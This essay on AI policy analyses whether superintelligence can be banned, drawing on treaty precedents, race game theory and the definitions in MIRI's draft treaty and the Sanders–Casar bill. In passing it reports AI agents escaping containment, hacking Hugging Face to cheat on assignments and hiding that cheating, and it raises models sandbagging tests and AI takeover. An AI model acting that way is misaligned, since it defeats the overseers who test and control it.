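Expectations of AI's economic and military value are very high. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a blog post about a 2025 strategy paper, thezvi explains that if AI could do most jobs, a country's economic power would depend on how much AI it could run, as it depends on labour today. Sufficiently advanced AI might also direct swarms of drones, attack computer networks and undermine nuclear deterrence. Nobody has expected anything comparable from human cloning.

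### Have people given up anything this valuable?

Advocates of a ban can reply that people have refused large benefits before. AI Impacts found that its three main cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) involved benefits worth hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars in total. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of building a nuclear plant about tenfold, and Italy banned nuclear power outright.

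However, the benefits would have gone mostly to the public. A company that builds a nuclear plant earns nothing from the cleaner air, and Pfizer could not have charged for every life that a faster vaccine trial saved. AI Impacts says it isn't clear whether the temptation for any particular company or government was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance. It expects AI companies to have an easier time collecting the value they create.

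The cases are more useful for explaining how restraint lasts. Restrictions kept engineers from learning to build nuclear plants more cheaply, and the high costs made the plants less attractive. A ban on superintelligence might benefit from the same effect if it came early enough. But AI companies have already sold their products widely, and AI Impacts is unsure whether limits on selling AI would do much to slow work on dangerous systems.

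Confident talk of inevitability has also been wrong before. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, recalls that *Wired* routinely told its readers between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was the future and that they should get used to it. (The same magazine published Bill Joy's essay on giving up dangerous research in the middle of that period.)

Drago's *Technocalvinism* argues that Mechanize's version of the claim cannot be tested. Its defenders can say that any technology people adopted offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology people didn't adopt lacked one. This is a good criticism of how Mechanize's essay handles history, but it doesn't help much with AI, because most people on both sides agree that superintelligence would offer an enormous advantage to anyone who could control it.

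### The chemicals that industry replaced

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, is probably the best example of governments banning a valuable product by treaty. These gases cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978, and manufacturers switched to other propellants. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

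The 1987 protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments soon tightened it, and rich countries had to stop almost all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them make the switch. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country could not expect to profit by refusing to join.

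Several things made it possible to replace CFCs:

- Users wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and did not care which chemical they used. Related chemicals could do most of the same jobs in modified equipment.
- A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and had the skills to make the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed limits for years, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its sales.
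- The law created a market. In 1986 DuPont said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made customers want them. Few people would have paid more for a new coolant while CFCs were cheap and legal.

The Montreal Protocol also required little trust between countries. In "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites American government estimates that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. If other countries had cheated, the United States would have gained less but would not have regretted its own cuts. A government that stops building AI while a rival continues, however, may regret it very much.

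The CFC ban therefore supports the claim that governments can ban a profitable product, but it also fits Mechanize's rule that such bans work when there are good substitutes. AI Impacts lists CFCs as a plausible case of resisted temptation but has not investigated it. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them.

Drago adds that people can create a substitute on purpose. Renewable energy was once too expensive to compete with coal, and governments and investors supported it until it could. He wants the same effort to go into AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. Renewable energy needed decades of support, however, and fossil fuels stayed on sale throughout.

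### What would a ban leave in place?

Tegmark thinks society already has a substitute for superintelligence in controllable AI tools. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate Shapira published, he describes two paths. Companies could keep improving tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars, which he believes could soon save more than a million lives a year. Or they could rush to build superintelligence. He would accept using tools and waiting 20 years for a safe superintelligence instead of getting an unsafe one in three.

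If he is right, a ban gives up only the extra value of superintelligence over the tools, and only for as long as the ban lasts. But the answer also depends on the ban. The wording of the *Statement on Superintelligence* covers only superintelligence, not narrower products. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much computation, and the related DeepSeek-R1 took about four times. Dozens of other models had also passed the limit by then.

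People could keep using all these models, but developers could not train successors on the same scale. They could not improve the old ones much either, because the treaty limits further training to about 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Because the treaty also restricts research on efficiency, general-purpose AI, which is what most of the industry sells, would barely advance.

The treaty is less strict about specialised AI. Scher and colleagues would let its technical body permit larger training runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, unless the United States or China objected. This would protect many of Tegmark's examples. The drafters admit that their plan would still give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also note that the US constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it seizes private property,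 such as chips, for public use.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he believes that some government action on AI will be necessary, but he wants it to be as surgical as possible because such action can "destroy economic value". A limit that most existing general-purpose products already exceed is not very narrowly targeted.

Barnett and colleagues think tools are a poor substitute. They point out that a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to push it, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without any workers. On this view, a ban that leaves only tools gives up most of the economic growth. It might also delay cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people now living, many of whom would die before Tegmark's 20 years were up.

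This is the best argument against a long ban, and pointing to existing products doesn't answer it. But it assumes that people would control the systems that find the cures. Also, under a treaty that bans the sale of full automation, tools would not have to match its productivity to compete. They would only need to be good enough that governments are not tempted to leave the treaty.

### What is an uncontrollable system worth?

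The remaining reply is that a superintelligence would be worthless or even harmful to a government that could not control it. Aguirre argues in the subtitle of one essay that such systems "would absorb power, not grant it". In the debate Shapira hosted, Tegmark called the competition to build superintelligence a "suicide race" and argued that China's leaders would never allow a company to make something that might overthrow them.

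Tegmark supported this with a story from Elon Musk, who said he told senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China in place of the Communist Party. Tegmark said China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. The story is weak evidence, since it is second-hand and China had already regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But a party so concerned with control would plausibly dislike the idea of being replaced.

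*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the military case for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a nuclear power. A system that powerful would also threaten the survival of the state that built it if the state lost control of it. A decisive lead would require a very sudden jump in ability, which is when control is most likely to fail. A rival who saw the jump coming might attack first. Even a superintelligence that obeyed orders would give the few people in charge of it more power than a democracy could safely contain.

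Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A simple calculation shows why that probability matters so much. Suppose a state gains *V* if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control, and loses *L* if control fails, which happens with probability *p*. If both rivals halt, each gets nothing and loses nothing. Racing then beats a mutual halt only if

(1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*.

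Let *L* be 1,000. If *V* is 10, the two sides are equal when *p* is 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. If *V* is 100, they are equal when *p* is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. The critics are therefore right that a bigger prize justifies a bigger risk. But someone who thinks control has a 50% chance of failing should prefer a mutual halt in both cases.

### Why a state might race anyway

A state that would prefer a mutual halt may still race if it expects its rival to. In this example, *V* = 10, *L* = 1,000 and *p* = 5%, and a state loses 10 if its rival wins and keeps control. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the risk stays at 5%. The table gives the state's average result.

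| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State halts | 0 | −59.5 |
| State races | −40.5 | −50 |

The state does better by halting if its rival halts too. If the rival races, the state faces the same 5% risk of disaster whatever it does, so it may as well try to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the four outcomes in the same order and calls the situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman also conclude that it is a trust dilemma, and think reliable inspections could give each side enough confidence to stop.

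In this example, the state should halt if it thinks its rival is less than 81% likely to race. If the harm from losing to the rival were 100 instead of 10, the threshold would drop to 44%. Fear of the other country can therefore wreck an agreement even when both governments believe superintelligence is dangerous.

The result changes if *p* is smaller. At half a percent, racing against a rival that has halted brings an average gain of almost 5, so a state would want to cheat even if it trusted its rival completely. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance would not be enough, and a treaty would also need penalties that outweigh the gain.

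The result also depends on whether a second competitor makes the race more dangerous, for example because both sides cut corners on safety. If joining the race raised the risk from 5% to 6%, the state would lose 60 on average by racing, and it would do slightly better by staying out, even if its rival continued.

Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model in which one country can be ahead and both can be unsure whether superintelligence is possible. They find that racing is most tempting when the two countries are nearly level, and that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive. Under some conditions, the leader prefers to pause but the country behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. This is worrying for a treaty between the United States and China, since China is only several months behind.

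The model uses a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing. In the simpler calculation above, this would make a mutual halt better whenever *L* is more than about 5.7 times *V*. The 15% figure is loosely based on surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Such answers can't show that researchers' average estimate is 15%, let alone that the true risk is. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Aguirre, also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban. They acknowledge, though, that there currently seems to be little room for a stable moratorium.

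### The disagreement over *p*

Much of the dispute over precedent is about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In his debate with Tegmark, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposes the ban, put the chance that AI systems would take over and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90% if governments don't adopt binding safety rules. They were answering slightly different questions, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

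With *V* at 10 and *L* at 1,000, racing has an average gain of about 9.9 under Ball's figure and an average loss of 899 under Tegmark's. Making the prize ten times larger would not change either man's conclusion, but it would matter to somebody in between. A person who puts *p* at 5% should prefer a mutual halt if *V* is 10 and a race if *V* is 100. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, which is barely enough to justify a halt if *V* is 100.

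Critics who call AI too valuable to ban usually assume that someone can control it, while advocates of a ban who compare it to germ weapons assume that no one can. Earlier bans can't settle which assumption is right, because none of them involved a technology that might outsmart the people who control it.

Agreement about *p* would not settle whether to ban superintelligence. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, yet Anthropic continues to build more capable models. They also report that Musk joined the race because he thought it would happen without him. Ball has further objections to a ban. He would regret a Chinese lead, but he fears tyranny more and thinks licensing AI could help a small group seize power.

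Governments have acted on a risk like this when scientists could measure it. The ozone hole over Antarctica helped persuade them in time that CFCs were dangerous. Researchers can test how today's AI models behave, but nobody knows how well those tests predict the behaviour of a superintelligence. Belrose doubted that anyone could persuade every government that controlling AI is as difficult as pessimists believe.

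## Can superintelligence be defined clearly enough to prohibit?

Governments that agreed about the danger would still have to define what they were banning, and Dean Ball doubts that they could do it well. In his debate with Max Tegmark, which Shapira hosted in November 2025, Ball said his fundamental objection was that superintelligence, and the idea of banning it, are "quite nebulous". Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and he said the plan left out the word "superintelligence" partly because its many authors could not be sure they all meant the same thing by it.

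### Ball's mathematician

Ball described an AI system that has largely solved mathematics, made a century's worth of progress in some sciences in five or ten years, writes code and reasons about law better than any person, and is speeding up AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark, but he expected a legal definition of superintelligence to forbid it anyway. In practice, he thought, legislators would draw the line at a future model that sounded too frightening, allowing GPT-6 but banning GPT-7.

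Ball also believes that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. Under a ban, only a group with official approval could do that. That group, perhaps a cartel of governments, would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

Nuclear weapons are a fair precedent for this worry. Tegmark pointed out that nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb, and that he could not start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory just by promising to be careful. But those rules bind private citizens, and the American government kept the weapons for itself. MIRI's draft treaty would avoid a monopoly by binding governments too. If Ball is right about research, though, nobody could gather the evidence needed to lift the ban. MIRI is in effect betting that scientists can learn enough from weaker systems.

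METR found that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, so part of Ball's example has already happened. No system has taken over anything, which supports Ball. But Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident that Sanders cited when he announced his bill to ban superintelligence. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating. A system's intelligence doesn't show whether people can control it, so a definition based on intelligence alone would treat a harmless AI mathematician the same as an uncontrollable one.

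### A ban or a licence?

Tegmark replied that the law does not need to define superintelligence. He argued that if credible experts think a system could cause harm, its developer should have to persuade an independent regulator that the risks are acceptably small. The regulator would not approve a system until the company could show that it would not overthrow the US government.

Tegmark compared this with thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused babies to be born without arms or legs. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not stop the next harmful drug, which might damage the kidneys instead. Regulators therefore ask companies for trial data on every side effect. Tegmark was wrong to say that thalidomide harmed over a hundred thousand American babies, but the true history supports his argument better. The drug harmed around 10,000 children worldwide and very few in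 the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept refusing to approve it without better evidence of safety, starting before anyone had linked it to missing limbs.

Ball observed that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system rather than a ban. Tegmark more or less agreed, saying the idea was inspired by how governments treat other technologies. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is considerably stricter, since it would forbid development until scientists broadly agree and the public consents. Under the system Tegmark described in the debate, a company could win approval by convincing a panel of experts, whatever the public thought. Ball said at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself, which seems fair.

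However, a licence that nobody can obtain has the same effect as a ban. Tegmark said that the builder of a nuclear reactor must show that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. He also said that he and three MIT students had studied a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker AI systems help people supervise stronger ones, and that it failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. A regulator who believed that figure would turn down every applicant.

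Ball doubted that a regulator could calculate the risk. Aviation officials check, for example, that the metal in a plane's turbine blades meets a technical standard, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody has a similar list of parts to check for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that officials need only a high-level figure, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure. But engineers get that figure from long experience of engines that failed, and advocates of a ban think the first failure of a superintelligence could leave no chance to learn from it.

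Ball also feared that decisions would become political, and that a panel of unions and other interested groups might block a good model because it threatened jobs. If the Supreme Court instead had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he still wouldn't support the law, but he wouldn't worry much about the outcome. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, a quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the government. That test is fairly close to the one Ball imagined for the court, and they mainly disagree about how often models would fail it.

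Licensing also requires a definition, because someone has to decide which products need a licence. Ball gave the example of Lumina, a company that released a gene-edited bacterium that is supposed to prevent tooth decay. He said Lumina did not have to consult the Food and Drug Administration because the law classes such bacteria as probiotics. Tegmark's test, that plausible experts think a system could cause harm, is vaguer than that classification. But mistakes in the definition are less serious under licensing. If the definition wrongly includes Ball's mathematician, its developer has to file evidence and wait, whereas under a ban the system could not exist.

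### Which precedents fit a licence?

The Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent for refusing something outright, so it mostly stops applying. Its members promised never to make an anthrax bomb, and no government would license one even if the applicant had shown it to be safe.

Cloning is a much closer precedent, at least in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration's policy of refusing permission on safety grounds is almost exactly Tegmark's scheme. That policy required no agreement on the moral status of embryos, the issue over which the bills in Congress failed. But it is weak evidence that such a scheme can withstand pressure, because hardly anybody has tried to clone a person. It also did not apply abroad, so a similar policy for AI would not solve the problem of foreign rivals.

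The closest precedents for licensing are drugs and aviation, which Tegmark had cited to the Senate in 2023. In the debate he added gain-of-function research on viruses. Scientists who do the most dangerous biological work need special facilities and advance approval, and he called self-improving AI a digital version of that work. These cases show that governments can demand evidence before they allow a risky activity, but they don't show humanity giving up a technology. Someone who argues for licensing instead of a ban therefore has to abandon most of the claim that bioweapons and cloning were meant to support.

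Tegmark said the statement's wording was vague on purpose, because the public must first agree that it wants a restriction, and experts can then work out the details. He compared this to the laws against child pornography, where people agreed on the need for a ban before they settled who counts as a child. Congress set the age limit at 16 in 1977 and raised it to 18 in 1984, so a law can start with an imperfect definition and be improved later. But agreement on the principle doesn't always lead to a treaty. At the UN, nearly every government wanted to forbid cloned babies, but the proposed treaty failed because they disagreed about research cloning.

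Ball accepted that the details may come eventually. He borrowed a comparison from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in which a driver starting a long trip can simply head for "Chicago" but needs a street and house number once they get close. Ball expects technical standards to develop gradually, perhaps followed by legal limits on what people may build. Tegmark worries that superintelligence will be built before those standards are ready.

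### Technique, purpose or quantity

Earlier bans have mainly defined what they prohibit by how it is made, what it is intended for, or some quantity that inspectors can measure.

Many cloning laws name a technique, so they can fail to clearly cover techniques their drafters didn't foresee. Britain's 1990 law banned replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo, which was how its drafters expected cloning to work. The technique used to create Dolly replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised egg. The law also described an embryo as something that results from fertilisation, and a cloned embryo doesn't. In November 2001 a judge ruled that the law did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament rushed through a new one within weeks. Higher courts later reversed the ruling.

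A law against superintelligence could likewise name the methods behind today's language models. Such a law would be too broad, because the same methods have harmless uses. Ball mentioned models that share ChatGPT's basic design but learn from genetic sequences instead of text. The law would also fail to cover any new method, which is a more serious fault for AI than for cloning. Only a handful of ways to clone a mammal have existed since 1996, whereas AI researchers publish new training methods all the time.

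The BWC defines its subject by purpose, which is why it still applies after fifty years of new biology. A purpose test would be harder to apply to superintelligence. Several companies have announced that they intend to build it, but a company could stop saying so and call the same project a research assistant, and might sincerely believe that this was all it was making. Unlike a weapons scientist who produces tonnes of anthrax and knows what it is for, an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

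The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a measurable limit by capping the yield of nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The usual equivalent for AI is a limit on training computation. But a bomb's yield measures its destructive power, while computation is only one input to an AI system's capabilities, and developers need less of it every year to reach the same level.

A law could also measure ability directly. Tegmark mentioned a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and others, which scores models on their progress towards artificial general intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, held back by gaps such as poor long-term memory. A legal limit of, say, 90% would take account of better algorithms, unlike a limit on computation. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the test, and examiners can score a model only after somebody has built it. Measuring violations afterwards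 was acceptable for the 1974 limit on nuclear tests, because a 170-kiloton test in the Nevada desert was no more likely to end the world than a 150-kiloton one.

### How MIRI combines two definitions

MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive abilities are so far beyond human ones that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Ball's mathematician would be legal under this definition if it is as harmless as he thinks. But no inspector could safely test for this ability, since the only conclusive proof would be an AI actually destroying humanity.

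The drafters therefore require members to presume that developers who exceed the treaty's training limits without authorisation aim to create a superintelligence. Inspectors only have to show that the training run exceeded the limits, without proving the developers' intent or predicting what the finished model will do.

Drink-driving laws often work the same way. They forbid driving while impaired, which is the real concern, and also set a limit on blood alcohol, which police can measure. The limit is an imperfect guide to danger, since some drivers over it would have got home safely and some under it crash.

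| System | Could it destroy humanity? | Training computation | Effect of MIRI's main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence that needs enormous resources | Yes | 10²⁸ FLOP | Correctly forbids it |
| Ball's mathematician | No, if Ball is right | 10²⁶ FLOP | Forbids it unnecessarily |
| Superintelligence from a far more efficient method | Yes | 10²¹ FLOP | Misses it |
| Small tool for studying proteins | No | 10²¹ FLOP | Correctly allows it |

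(The figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows what a superintelligence would take.)

So far the limit's mistakes have all been false alarms. Companies have trained dozens of models above it, and none was a superintelligence by MIRI's own definition. The drafters accept these false alarms because they think missing a single superintelligence could be fatal. Their reasoning is sound if the danger is as great as they believe, but it means the treaty would in practice ban large training runs in order to prevent superintelligence.

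The limit could also miss a danger that involves no new training. Thousands of copies of an existing model might together do something that no single copy could. The attack on Hugging Face involved a large group of agents, though it fell far short of what MIRI fears.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for combining a broad definition with specific ones. It forbids any toxic chemical that somebody intends as a weapon, and separate lists of chemicals, with quantities, determine what companies must declare and inspectors may check. The nerve agent that poisoned people in Salisbury in 2018 was on none of the lists, but the general rule already made it illegal as a weapon. Members listed that family of agents the following year. MIRI's broad definition could similarly cover cases where somebody found a way round the numerical limits. However, the convention is less restrictive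 for industry. It lets a factory make many tonnes of most listed chemicals if the factory declares them and has a peaceful use for them, while MIRI would make no such allowance for a company that wants to train a large general-purpose model.

British campaigners have their own definition. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, covers AI that can seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This is a lower bar than the destruction of humanity, and might include a hacking system that could only disable the police or the army's communications. Many people would want to ban such a system too, but they don't usually mean that by superintelligence. The firm notes that bills from individual members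 very rarely become law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar also defines superintelligence by its capabilities. In their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar include any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. They also include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government.

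The summary doesn't specify whether a system has to match an average person or an expert, and "undermining" could include writing effective propaganda. The word "match" is especially important because, if matching human ability is enough, the bill forbids what most researchers call artificial general intelligence, and developers would reach the forbidden point sooner. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report from the day the sponsors unveiled the full bill, mentions only systems that *exceed* human ability.

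The bill also forbids systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen quotes the bill's definition of these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six on its list, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. According to Schlangen and to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list includes the capacity to:

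- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help somebody to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Like MIRI's computing limit, the list is meant to stop developers well before they reach a superintelligence. It has the advantage of naming things people fear, but some of the traits are very common. For example, a chatbot that can bluff at poker or write a convincing letter from a fake bank has the capacity to deceive humans.

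Schlangen's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. When the sponsors announced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the bill's list of prohibited capabilities. Schlangen grants that whether AI "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, but points out that the word "automate" is unqualified.

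A court might read the clause more narrowly. Automating "the process" of AI research could mean doing all of it, in which case Claude might not qualify, since Anthropic estimated that it led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August. But a developer who faces up to 20 years in prison shouldn't have to guess which reading applies, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague. In 2015 the Supreme Court threw out part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk" of injury, because judges could not tell which crimes those were. The phrase "could lead to" is no clearer, although a specific list of traits makes it easier to defend.

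The bill largely matches Ball's prediction. His AI mathematician speeds up AI research, so it has a forbidden trait even if it is otherwise harmless. Ball had imagined a law taking effect two model generations after GPT-5, but this one would apparently apply to models already in use.

Schlangen also objects, less convincingly, that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Hardly anyone would build an uncontrollable system on purpose, so a law that punished only intentional violations would miss the people it most needs to deter. Ball himself said that companies should be free to release new technology as long as they don't behave with "reckless disregard or gross negligence". But recklessness is hard to judge when nobody is sure which systems the law forbids, so this objection depends mostly on the one about definitions.

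### What the sponsors say in reply

Sanders and Casar use nuclear and industrial precedents. They compare the prison terms they propose to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". On a call with reporters, Sanders named the Chernobyl disaster and a global pandemic as examples of the scale of harm he feared. Casar said that no other industry works by voluntary commitments.

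The bill lacks the kind of clear definition that underlies nuclear penalties. American law defines an atomic weapon largely by its principal purpose, and somebody who builds a bomb knows that it is a bomb. But a company could train a model to write software and discover afterwards that it can also speed up AI research. The sponsors partly allow for this by having a new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. The ability to do AI research would be harder to remove, because it consists largely of skill in programming and mathematics, which is among the main things customers pay for.

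Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. His remarks, made two months before Schlangen's article, leave open whether a general-purpose model with a listed trait would be legal. For systems outside the ban, the bill sets up something close to Tegmark's licensing scheme. Developers of advanced AI would have to submit plans before they start and get approval before they release anything to the public.

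The sponsors could also reply that they meant to include today's models. They describe what those models can do as a reason for the bill, and supporters of a halt want to stop at roughly the present level. That would be consistent, but the bill's title would then be misleading, because the ban would begin long before superintelligence. Cappelletti quotes two supporters of the bill who work at leading AI companies, a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Both stress the danger and don't discuss the drafting. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

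Some opponents would reject a ban however well it defined superintelligence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, before they had released its full text. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable systems could speed up medicine and lower costs for families.

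An earlier bill puts similar language to a safer use. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a federal testing programme. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would look at whether systems could work alone for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and perhaps modify themselves to escape control. Its purpose, in the text on Congress.wiki, is to give Congress evidence for later rules. If officials include a harmless system by mistake, the developer loses some time to testing but faces no prison sentence. The results might also show which traits come before a loss of control, which people who list such traits now largely have to guess.

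Casar has since suggested a narrower ban. In an interview released on 11 November 2026, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thought some Republicans might support it. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, but according to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

Such a law would be difficult to write because people have always used technology to improve technology. In the debate, Ball cited iron tools that make better iron and computers that help design better computers. Tegmark replied that people were involved in each of those loops, and that progress could become extremely fast without them. A workable law might therefore require people to keep doing some part of AI research, but Casar would have to specify which part and how much, while the companies hand more of the work to AI each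 month.
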